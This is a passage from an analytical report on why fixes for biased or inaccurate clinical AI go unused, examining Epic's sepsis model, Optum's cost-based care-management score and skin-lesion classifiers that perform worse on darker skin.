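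Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local training, according to Patel and colleagues. A large system can reach that easily, since Michigan sees nearly that many in four months. The two critical access hospitals (small, remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds) in the Mass General Brigham study together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need nearly three years of records to reach Epic's minimum. An independent hospital, unlike one in a larger system, also has no sister hospitals to pool data with.

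It also needs people who can do the work. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people who oversee predictive models at 13 US academic centers, most of whom brought up limited resources. One center relied on the interviewee, a faculty member and about half of a statistician's time. "It's expensive," this person said, adding that funding the work was the hardest part. Another said that smaller hospitals "typically just take the vendor package". These are second-hand accounts from people at large hospitals, but they fit with what some hospitals told STAT in 2021, that refining version 1 had helped patients and had taken at least a year.

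Nobody required the switch, either. Most such software falls outside device review, so no regulator had asked for evidence on version 1 or set a date for retiring it. Hospitals report to Medicare on their sepsis care, but that measure covers how they treat patients, not how well their alarm works. This kind of product can get FDA clearance, as a competitor's continuous sepsis monitor did in May 2026. It was the first to do so, according to the company's announcement, published by Health IT Outcomes as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

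A poor sepsis alarm also does little visible damage. Clinicians at Michigan had usually started testing or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so in most cases they were already acting whether or not the alarm went off. When both the staff and the model miss a patient, the case looks like a hard diagnosis rather than a software failure. The false alarms are visible, but a hospital that has always had them may see them as normal.

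Some hospitals believed version 1 was saving lives. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis mortality had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health after it adopted the model, and that Yale had found a 7% cut in sepsis deaths. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital fell by 44% after alerts began.

They also explain why such results can mislead. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 septic patients a year and 20 die, a death rate of 20%. An alarm campaign makes everyone more alert to sepsis, and the next year the hospital also diagnoses 40 patients with mild cases it would once have missed, one of whom dies. The death rate falls to 21 in 140, or 15%, even though no lives have been saved. A hospital executive who sees only the two percentages will feel little urgency to replace the model.

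A better model may also not be the best use of the hospital's effort. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18% reduction in mortality after a New Jersey health system connected Epic's deterioration index to automatic calls for a rapid response team. The index is at best moderately accurate. If the result holds up, how staff respond to an alert may matter as much as a few hundredths of AUROC, and a hospital with one project team could sensibly work on the response first. Nobody has yet shown that moving from version 1 to version 2 reduces deaths. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to answer that, and Dutta and colleagues list it as future work.

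Hospitals that waited in 2023 or 2024 had a further excuse, because their only evidence of the improvement came from Epic, whose figures for version 1 had not held up outside its own tests. The first outside validation of version 2, from a single emergency department, came out in 2025, and the four-system study followed in February 2026. Epic's figures for version 2 turned out to be about right, since its AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 were within the range that Wong and colleagues later found.

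### Which hospitals test what they buy

A hospital that never measures version 1 on its own patients has little reason to replace it. The best national evidence on local testing, the federal survey by Chang and colleagues, shows some improvement. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that had evaluated all or most of them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients, rose from 44% to 57%.

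The survey's headline numbers are higher (74% for bias in 2024) because they include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. A separate *Health Affairs* analysis of the 2023 answers, summarized by MedTech Dive, put accuracy testing at 61%. That is close to the stricter "all or most" figure for the same year, which is therefore probably the better guide. When asked about bias in 2024, 21% of hospitals said they didn't know.

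Testing was more common at hospitals that were medium or large, urban, part of a system, or using Epic, the market-leading record vendor. Small, rural and independent hospitals tested less, and they are also the least able to fine-tune a model locally. They are therefore the most likely to run a model unchanged without finding out how well it works there.

Even among well-staffed academic centers, only four of the 13 in the interview study made algorithmic bias or equity a priority when overseeing models. Wong and colleagues checked version 2 for bias at their four sites and found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the underlying sepsis rates would predict. That finding may not hold at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

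Hospitals have continued to rely on their record vendors. In the 2025 round of the national survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their record vendor (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Hospitals using Epic were 21 percentage points more likely to have predictive AI, after adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics.

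### Epic's answer to the pooled evidence

In March 2026, Patel and colleagues pooled the outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 22 studies and more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic's tool for predicting which patients will miss an appointment scored 0.62, compared with the company's figure of 0.77, and its readmission model scored 0.70, compared with the company's 0.73. No tool averaged above 0.79.

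The sepsis average comes from only three studies of version 1, two of them from Michigan and the third covering the nine networked hospitals. The spread between hospitals is more informative than the average, because for every tool at least 93% of the variation in results reflected real differences between sites or studies rather than chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that a model trained once and deployed everywhere will fall well short of its advertised accuracy at some sites, and they recommend fine-tuning all such tools locally.

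In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that most of the studies had tested the company's first-generation models. The spokesperson said that the current sepsis model has localization built in and that researchers had validated it at four health systems. Epic added that the paper's main finding matched the guidance it already gives customers.

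All of this is accurate, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first-generation sepsis model on patients seven months before the paper came out, so the pooled results described a product in service. As in 2021, Epic agreed that a model needs local work and treated that work as the customer's job. Unlike the first version, version 2 gives customers a tool that can do it.

### Whether weak demand explains the delay

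If known fixes go unused because buyer demand is weak, we would expect a vendor to act soon after important customers complain. The first half of this history fits that prediction. Researchers at a large customer published a test with damaging results, employees at several major health systems told STAT they were worried, and a corrected model appeared the following year. Without Epic's internal records, outsiders can't tell whether the complaints prompted the correction or the work was already under way.

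After that the explanation has to change, because Epic had built the fix and charged nothing for it, yet many hospitals still didn't adopt it. They may have wanted a better alarm but put other projects first because they would have had to supply the staff. The cost-of-data explanation also fits only loosely, since hospitals already owned the records they needed but lacked people to prepare them.

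Epic could have sped up the move to version 2 by announcing an end date for version 1, doing the local training itself for small customers, or making version 2 a condition of its honor roll payments. Any of these steps would have lost the company money or goodwill, and because it earns nothing directly from the sepsis model, it had little commercial reason to act unless customers pressed it to.

An end date would also carry a risk for patients. Some hospitals can't train version 2 on their own patients, so they would have to run it as supplied or go without. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study and Mass General Brigham all did this training first, so their results don't show how well version 2 works without it, which is how a small independent hospital would most likely use it.

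## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals that wanted Epic's better sepsis model had to do months of work with their own records. The published fix for a score that Optum sells needed almost no new data, and Optum's technical staff helped build it. If vendors leave fixes unused mainly because of the data work they require, this one should have reached customers quickly.

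Optum is the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer. Its Impact Pro software scores patients by risk, and health systems use the scores to decide whom to enroll in care management. These programs give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so places are expensive and limited. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the US each year. This paper is the audit that one of the interviewed developers brought up.

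### Why an accurate forecast was biased

In the health system the researchers studied, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

The model used the previous year's insurance claims, which list a patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Optum excluded race. The model's label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This is a proxy label, an easily recorded quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the one that matters, which here is how much a patient needs help. Claims databases don't record that need, but they do record the cost of every visit, and sicker people generally cost more. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry.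 When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used scores, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

Spending depends on how much care people get as well as on how ill they are. Suppose two patients both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. One sees a specialist every few months, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other doesn't see a specialist because he can't easily take time off work or get to a clinic, and his care costs $7,200. A good cost model will forecast both figures correctly. If a care-management program takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will leave out the man and enroll the woman, who already sees a specialist.

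The gap in this example is about the size of the real one. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. Black patients had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers list likely causes, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but they could not separate these with their data.

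### The 2019 audit

Researchers outside a company can rarely see both a commercial score and the health of the people it ranks. Obermeyer and colleagues could, because they worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. They had the model's inputs, its training label and the patients' medical records, and they compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

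Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrollment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients' blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed worse health.

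Comparing Black patients' share of the sample (12%) with their share of those above the automatic cutoff (17.7%) would have missed this. Black patients were sicker on average, so a score based on illness would have selected even more of them. To estimate how many, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

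A real model would probably fall short of the simulated result, because it would have to predict how many conditions patients had, while the simulation used the actual number. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same design but a different label for each. The table shows whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
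|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. That is a large effect for a change that required no new patients or inputs, though 26.7% is still well short of 46.5%.

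### Replacing the label

The researchers contacted Optum only after finishing their analysis. Optum repeated it on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The two teams then tried a fix. They kept the patients, inputs and training process the same but changed the label from future cost to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This measure probably favors the new score somewhat, because it counts chronic conditions and the new label included predicted health. Still, relabeling is a stronger example of a known fix than most, because it had now worked in one hospital's data and in a national data set, and the vendor had seen both results.

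Obermeyer told Nature, for *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), that the engineering was easy because "you just rerun the algorithm with another variable", and that choosing the variable was the hard part. The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is also a proxy for illness. Patients who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, in which case the count makes them look healthier than they are. The new label therefore reduces the bias from unequal access but doesn't remove it.

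Later research has made the choice of label easier to test. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels, using only 1,024 patient records, half from Black patients and half from White patients. They trained a small neural network to compress and reconstruct the records, then used how quickly its errors fell with more data to estimate how many records each group would need. A large difference in this estimate between groups with the same label suggests that the label doesn't mean the same thing for both.

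Among patients labeled high-risk by total cost, one racial group needed an estimated 1.4 times as many records as the other (a Black-White difference of 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). Labeling by avoidable cost also produced a significant gap. When the label was based on chronic conditions, the researchers could not distinguish the gap from zero. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained whichever label they used. The researchers already knew the right answer from the 2019 audit, so this test was easier than testing a new product would be. But a vendor with a few candidate labels could run a similar check before building anything.

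A vendor can also reduce the harm while still predicting cost, by leaving out some inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proved that when a model is trained on a proxy label, an extra input can make its predictions of true need worse. Developers often include every input they have, on the theory that extra information can't hurt. Call the true need Y, the proxy Y′, the existing inputs X and a possible extra input Z. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y whenever the average of Cov(Y, Z | X) is zero or has the opposite sign to the average of Cov(Y′, Z | X). In other words, an input does harm if it helps to predict the proxy but, among patients who are otherwise alike, is unrelated to true need or related to it in the opposite direction.

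Past spending may be an input of this kind. Among people with the same diagnoses and test results, those who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but they may be no sicker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the audit's data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted future cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

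### Optum's reply and New York's letter

UnitedHealth Group said the researchers had validated that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", according to a statement quoted in Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. The audit supports the company's claim about cost. The company also said the software uses more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care that doctors can address.

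Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" in a statement that Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It said the cost model was one of many things customers should consider when choosing patients, and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. An industry analyst made a similar point in Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019), asking whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical center had used it.

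Doctors at the audited health system had a say in enrollment, but they corrected very little of the score's bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the system had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness in each band. Doctors also received no prompt about patients who scored below the 55th percentile, however sick those patients were. Other health systems may have used the score more carefully, but nobody has published a comparable check.

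Optum's marketing also makes it harder to blame only the customers. Its product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, says the software helps "identify individuals who will benefit most from population health management programs". A buyer who read that would reasonably use the score to choose patients for care management.

Within days, on October 25, 2019, the heads of New York State's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive. They told the company to investigate and show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory, or to stop using it. They called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone had intended them. The letter was the first step in an investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. That December, two US senators also wrote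 to UnitedHealth, four other large health companies and two federal agencies, as Senator Ron Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

There seems to be no public account of how New York's investigation ended. Obermeyer later credited the senators' letters with "a great impact" but did not say what had changed.

### What the companies sold afterward

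In the 2019 paper, Obermeyer and colleagues said they were continuing to work with Optum, unpaid, and hoped to put the improvements into a future version. At a February 2024 Senate Finance Committee hearing, published as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Obermeyer said that he and the company's technical teams had rebuilt the model to be much less biased. But he said it was "not totally clear" whether Optum was selling the new version or the original.

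Obermeyer was more definite about the industry as a whole. In written testimony for the same hearing, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". Under questioning, he explained that no company had publicly disavowed them and that he had seen no evidence that they had been withdrawn, which is weaker than direct evidence of use. Senator Wyden's rough guess at the hearing was that 100 million patients were still affected, but Obermeyer did not offer a count of his own.

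Optum's product page, in a copy saved in September 2024, still offers the software both for choosing patients and for forecasting spending, but it doesn't name the label behind either use. To identify the label themselves, researchers would need a current customer's scores and the same patients' health records, as the 2019 team had. Even then, they would learn about only one customer, and others might run a different version. Optum may have adopted the fix years ago without announcing it. A company under investigation for discrimination might not want to publicize a correction that looks like an admission, though this is only a guess. Optum could clear this up by publishing what its current score predicts.

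One competitor, the actuarial firm Milliman, did publish a test of its risk scores, which it sells under the name MARA. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) tested two of the scores on Medicare patients. MARA scores also predict cost, but Milliman had chosen not to use past cost as an input and made only limited use of procedure codes, which is close to what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later recommended. In the top 3% of scores from one of the models, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients of similar ages had 21.7. Rode and Leida reported finding no evidence of racial bias.

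In this study, a company tested its own product and counted only conditions that doctors had recorded in claims. Rode and Leida acknowledge that undiagnosed illness could hide a bias. The Medicare patients also differed from those in the 2019 audit. Once matched for age, Black patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions as White patients and cost slightly more, at $978 a month compared with $915. These data therefore lacked the gap in spending that had biased Optum's score. MARA may be better designed, or this may have been an easy population to test it on. Running both companies' scores on the same patients would show which.

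### Why a buyer might prefer a cost forecast

Many health systems that buy these scores bear financial risk. Under some contracts with insurers, a hospital keeps part of the savings if it spends less than expected on a group of patients and takes a loss if it spends more. Government Technology reports that hospitals adopted tools like Impact Pro partly to manage such contracts. Every patient in the 2019 audit was covered by one. For these buyers, a prediction of next year's spending is useful in itself, and a patient who is very ill but whose care costs little is not a financial problem.

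Insurers have a similar interest. Stephen Hemsley, UnitedHealth Group's chief executive, told Congress in January 2026 that insurers are among the few in health care "incentivized to keep the cost of care as low as possible" while maintaining good outcomes (*Testimony of Stephen J. Hemsley*, 2026). He was speaking about insurance in general, not Impact Pro. Still, helping an underserved patient see a doctor regularly may raise that patient's bills for a while. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management tends to increase spending on primary care and home help even when it prevents emergencies. Katherine Baicker, an economist at the University of Chicago, told the 2024 hearing that insurers and employers may never see the return on care that prevents a heart attack 20 or 30 years later, because by then the patient is on Medicare.

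A label that fails patients can still suit the buyer, but the audit's figures suggest that their interests conflict less than they seem to. Even a buyer who wanted only to save money would do better with a less biased label than the one Optum used. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergency visits and hospital stays. If a health system's patients will run up $100 million in those costs next year, then going by the table, the top 3% chosen by total cost would account for $18.7 million of it, and the top 3% chosen by chronic conditions would account for $18.2 million. Choosing the top 3% by avoidable cost would capture $21.5 million, and would also raise the Black share of the group to 21.0%, from 14.1% when choosing by total cost.

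Total cost is the better label for forecasting the whole budget. Rode and Leida list other uses for such scores, including setting payments to private Medicare and Medicaid plans. A vendor that sells one score for all these purposes has a reason to keep predicting total cost, particularly if customers compare products the way the Society of Actuaries did. Vendors could sell one score for budgeting and another for choosing patients, and label each clearly. Obermeyer asked the Senate to require clear labeling because many cost forecasts are sold as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". Nobody has published evidence that buyers turned down a health-based score, so weak demand is a plausible but unproven explanation.

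### A health system that builds its own scores

The Veterans Health Administration (VA) is the largest integrated health system in the US, with more than 9 million enrolled veterans. It builds risk scores for its own clinics, so it is both vendor and buyer. Its main score, Care Assessment Need, predicts hospitalization, death, or either of the two, over 90 days and over a year, but not cost. The VA also has more reason than most insurers to care about a patient's health in 20 years, since it may still be treating that patient.

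A better label did not get rid of bias, though. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a then-unpublished analysis suggesting that the one-year death model missed high-risk Black veterans more often than White ones. Age influences that model's predictions most, and Black veterans die younger on average, so the model may underestimate the risk to a sick 60-year-old Black veteran. The VA also checked a separate opioid-risk score, using records from more than 4.2 million patients, and found that its error rates differed by race, even though neither this score nor the death model uses race as an input.

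The VA looked for these faults and published them, which Optum had not done before outsiders audited its score. Correcting them took longer, and VA teams were still working on both models in 2023. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) examines another weakness, the aging of a version of Care Assessment Need that the VA trained on 2016 records and began using in January 2019.

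The VA moved much faster to replace a formula for estimating kidney function. Older versions adjusted the result for Black patients in a way that could make their kidneys look healthier than they were and delay treatment. Two medical societies backed a replacement without the adjustment in September 2021, and the VA ordered all its laboratories to switch by April 1, 2022. A formula is easier to replace than a predictive model, and VA doctors had helped lead the national effort to change this one. List and colleagues say that other corrections often depend on a clinician who pushes for them and finds the resources, because not every specialty in the VA has a central office that can order a change.

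## Skin-image AI and the cost of collecting diverse data

The usual published fix for AI that examines skin is to train it on more images of dark skin with confirmed diagnoses, which are slow and expensive to collect. Optum, by contrast, could replace its label without recruiting any new patients. If cost keeps vendors from using known fixes, the effect should be easiest to see in skin-image AI.

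Most of these products use a photograph to estimate whether a spot on the skin is cancerous. The photograph is taken with an ordinary camera or through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier that a clinician holds against the skin. Researchers usually sort patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, skin that always burns and never tans, to type VI, skin that never burns. The scale describes how skin reacts to sun, so it is only a rough guide to skin color.

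### Why accuracy falls on dark skin

A classifier learns which colors, edges and textures go with which diagnosis in its training images. On dark skin, the same disease can look different: inflammation that is red on light skin may look purple or gray, and a dark mole stands out less. If few training images show dark skin, mistakes on them add little to the total error that training reduces, so a model can score well without learning those patterns. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a July 2026 review, reports that mainstream models still rely heavily on a few public archives, such as HAM10000 and ISIC, which contain few images of darker skin (Fitzpatrick types IV to VI).

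The best-known test of the problem is Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues' *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022). It introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of light, medium and dark skin with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Existing models' AUROC was 27% to 36% lower on DDI than in their original tests, so a model that had scored 0.90 would score about 0.58 to 0.66. Judged against the biopsies, both the models and dermatologists did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases.

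Fine-tuning the models on DDI images closed the gap between light and dark skin. But the team measured this on images from the same small collection, so the improvement may not hold at another hospital. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an early version of the study, explains that the team could test only a few models because most developers don't share theirs. In that version, one of the three models did equally well on the lightest and darkest skin when the disease was common. The evidence for diverse training data as a fix is therefore weaker than the evidence for Optum's new label.

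*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) questions whether skin tone is the main problem. The older archives consist largely of moles and tumors, so a model trained on them has had few examples of eczema or ringworm. The team tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar diseases from that of skin tone. They froze a model that had learned to distinguish eight kinds of moles and tumors, then fitted a simple classifier to its output for each new data set. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy in each category. The model scored 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on a set made up mostly of rashes, infections and other noncancerous conditions in seven categories, where guessing would score about 0.14. On DDI, where the task was only to tell malignant from benign, the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by 0.14, and the lightest group scored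 worst.

These raw numbers exaggerate the difference between the two causes, because guessing scores 0.5 on a two-way choice, which leaves less room for a gap. As a share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, unfamiliar diseases lowered the model's score by about 49 points and skin tone lowered it by 28. The skin-tone figure is also uncertain. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so the raw gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.28. Still, the result suggests that a vendor could pay for thousands of images of cancer in dark skin and have a model that still can't recognize eczema.

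Other recent evaluations mostly find a gap in accuracy between lighter and darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies and found an AUROC of about 0.88. Accuracy tended to be higher in skin types I to III than in types IV to VI. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested the chatbot on 324 biopsy-confirmed images and found it significantly less accurate on melanoma in types III to VI than in types I and II. OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models, which may do better.

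Some consumer skin cancer apps are too inaccurate for skin tone to be the main worry. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports on a Northwestern Medicine study, published on December 1, that tested ten phone apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. No app met the accuracy benchmarks for both detecting suspicious spots and recognizing harmless ones, and one missed all 20 melanomas.

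### What goes into a confirmed image

DermaSensor, a Miami company, sells a handheld device of the same name that shines light on a suspicious spot and analyzes how it scatters. It then recommends that the primary care doctor either investigate further or monitor the spot. The company's chairman said developing the device took 12 years and tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Rani, 2024). Those figures cover all of the development, including the hardware, but the company's main clinical study gives an idea of how much of the work is collecting data.

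The first cost is recruiting participants. According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces as *DEN230008* (2024), 30 primary care doctors at 22 sites in the US and Australia recruited 1,005 participants who had 1,579 suspicious spots in total. Doctors biopsied every spot, and two to five specialist pathologists reviewed each result, depending on how serious it was and whether they agreed. The biopsies found 48 melanomas or severely atypical moles, about one for every 33 spots.

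A developer could skip the biopsies and ask dermatologists to label photographs, which is far cheaper. But Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists' judgments are less reliable on dark skin, so a model trained on those labels would learn more mistakes about the patients such models already serve worst. For rashes, which doctors often diagnose by eye, expert labels may be the only labels a developer can get.

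Consent is another expense. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) says that skin images remain personal even without a name, and that patients should be able to have theirs removed. A developer therefore has to track which patient each image came from for as long as it holds the data.

Getting access to existing records can be the slowest part of collecting data. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, his December 2025 testimony to Congress, Obermeyer, who led the Optum audit, said it took "a full 10 years" to build the data he needed to predict sudden cardiac death from heart tracings. He ended up working with collaborators in Sweden because it was quicker and easier there. He said that record vendors commonly restrict access to images and heart tracings or charge integration fees, and that unclear privacy rules force companies to hire consultants to remove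 patients' identities from images and notes. Obermeyer has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded a company that assembles health data, but his account fits with that of the Chilean developers who had to beg for referrals. A skin-AI team would also get data sooner in Sweden, but would mostly be adding more images of light skin.

Collecting diverse data also takes time, during which a vendor may go on selling the uncorrected product. The 656 images in the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset took years to put together, according to Stanford Medicine's *Training physicians and algorithms in dermatology diversity* (2022). The money came from an award funded by L'Oréal and a melanoma charity, not from the vendors. The charity describes the project in *Improving AI Performance for People of Color* (2022).

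### How many people it takes to find 100 melanomas

Melanoma is the most expensive disease to collect cases of in dark skin, because it is so rare there. In the US, roughly 30 in every 100,000 White people develop it each year, compared with about 1 in every 100,000 Black people. To observe 100 new cases in five years, a study would have to follow about 67,000 White people or 2 million Black people.

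Researchers usually collect skin images at clinics, from people who already have a suspicious spot, so they need far fewer participants than if they sampled the general public. In DermaSensor's study, the 729 participants with lighter skin (types I to III) had 36 melanomas or severely atypical moles, or one for every 20 people. The 276 with darker skin (types IV to VI) had 12, or one for every 23. At those rates, finding 100 cases would take about 2,000 participants in the lighter group and 2,300 in the darker one. Recruiting at specialist clinics should take even fewer, since another doctor has usually screened the patients first.

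The thirtyfold difference seems to have vanished, but that is partly because of who was in the darker group. Because 976 of the 1,005 participants identified as White, at least 247 of the 276 people with "dark" Fitzpatrick types (IV to VI) must have been White people who tan easily. Only seven participants identified as Black, so the study provides very little evidence about Black patients.

Recruiting at clinics reduces the number of people a study has to examine, but it can't increase the number of cases. Suppose a clinic serves an area with 600,000 White residents and 100,000 Black residents. It can expect about 180 melanomas a year among the White residents and one among the Black residents. At that rate, collecting 100 cases would take less than seven months for White patients and a century for Black patients. To collect 100 Black cases in five years, a developer would need 20 such clinics,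 each with its own contract, ethics approval and trained staff. A vendor that spends its money where it adds the most accuracy will therefore keep collecting images of light skin.

The cases that reach a clinic may also be unusual. If doctors are slower to recognize melanoma on dark skin, the cases they refer may be more advanced and easier to identify. Melanomas in Black patients are also more likely to appear on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, all of which DermaSensor's study excluded.

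These obstacles don't apply to eczema, which is common in people of every skin color. A developer could collect hundreds of cases in dark skin at one busy clinic. Cost is therefore a reasonable excuse for knowing little about melanoma in Black patients, but not for knowing little about the common conditions on which Kunwor and colleagues found the largest loss of accuracy.

### What the FDA asked for

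The FDA authorized DermaSensor in January 2024 as the first device of its kind for doctors who are not dermatologists. The FDA's decision summary shows that the amount of evidence falls quickly as skin gets darker. In the table, "melanomas" includes severely atypical moles. The last column comes from a study in which 77 doctors judged images of spots with and without the device's result.

| Fitzpatrick type | Training set | Participants in main study | Melanomas the device caught | Melanomas in the study of doctors |
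|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 67 | 99 | 10 of 10 | 4 |
| II | 332 | 278 | 11 of 12 | 9 |
| III | 244 | 352 | 11 of 14 | 7 |
| IV | 46 | 148 | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| V | 8 | 110 | 5 of 6 | 3 |
| VI | 3 | 18 | 1 of 1 | 0 |

The skin type of another 367 people in the training set is unknown. The company reported that, across all skin cancers, the device caught 96% in types I to III and 92% in types IV to VI, according to Medical Device Network. The small difference is reassuring, particularly because melanin can interfere with devices that work by light. For melanoma in the darker group, the device caught 10 of 12 cases and primary care doctors caught 8 of the same 12. With so few cases, the device's true detection rate for melanoma in this group could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

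The FDA accepted this evidence but attached conditions. The label must warn doctors that data on melanoma in skin types IV to VI are limited, and that they should rely mainly on clinical concern when deciding whether to refer these patients. The agency also required more testing once the device is on sale, in groups representative of the US population, as Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* reports.

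That testing has produced no results yet. The company's study began in October 2024, aims for 396 participants and should finish collecting its main data in April 2027, according to BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*. The National Brain Tumor Society's copy of the registry entry lists two sites, in coastal towns in Florida and North Carolina, and its entry criteria don't mention skin type. If the mix of skin types and the melanoma rate are the same as before, the study will add about five melanoma cases in skin types IV to VI. It may add more, because it accepts only spots that look like melanoma. Meanwhile, DermaSensor (2026) announced in June that it had approval to sell the device in Europe and was working with Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

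The FDA has since written similar requirements into a general rule. Its March 2026 order in the Federal Register, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), moved skin-cancer devices for dermatologists into a lower risk class. Companies must now test across skin types, break down results by subgroup, describe the patients in the training data and name any group for whom the device may not work well. They must also study the device after sale unless the FDA waives this, and the agency generally expects them to finish enrolling patients within 36 months. Most of the FDA's outside advisers had thought there was too little information to set such rules, and several wanted more evidence from real-world use.

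The order covers only devices for trained physicians. At the time, the FDA had not authorized any app that lets the public check their own skin. Under the order, a company that adds to its training data will probably need a new clearance or a change control plan.

### Whether cheaper data led to uptake

The July 2026 review found mainstream models still relying on the older archives, although the diverse DDI set has been public since 2022 and other sets followed. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites collections from India and sub-Saharan Africa, and one that researchers gathered through web search advertisements. If cost is the main obstacle, vendors should have started using diverse images once somebody else had paid for them.

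Vendors have some good reasons for leaving these image sets unused. A few hundred images can't do much to change a model trained on tens of thousands. The set gathered through advertisements has 6,517 usable images but few cancers. Some licenses allow only noncommercial research. The images may also be the wrong kind for a device. DermaSensor, for example, analyzes scattered light, so it can't learn from photographs.

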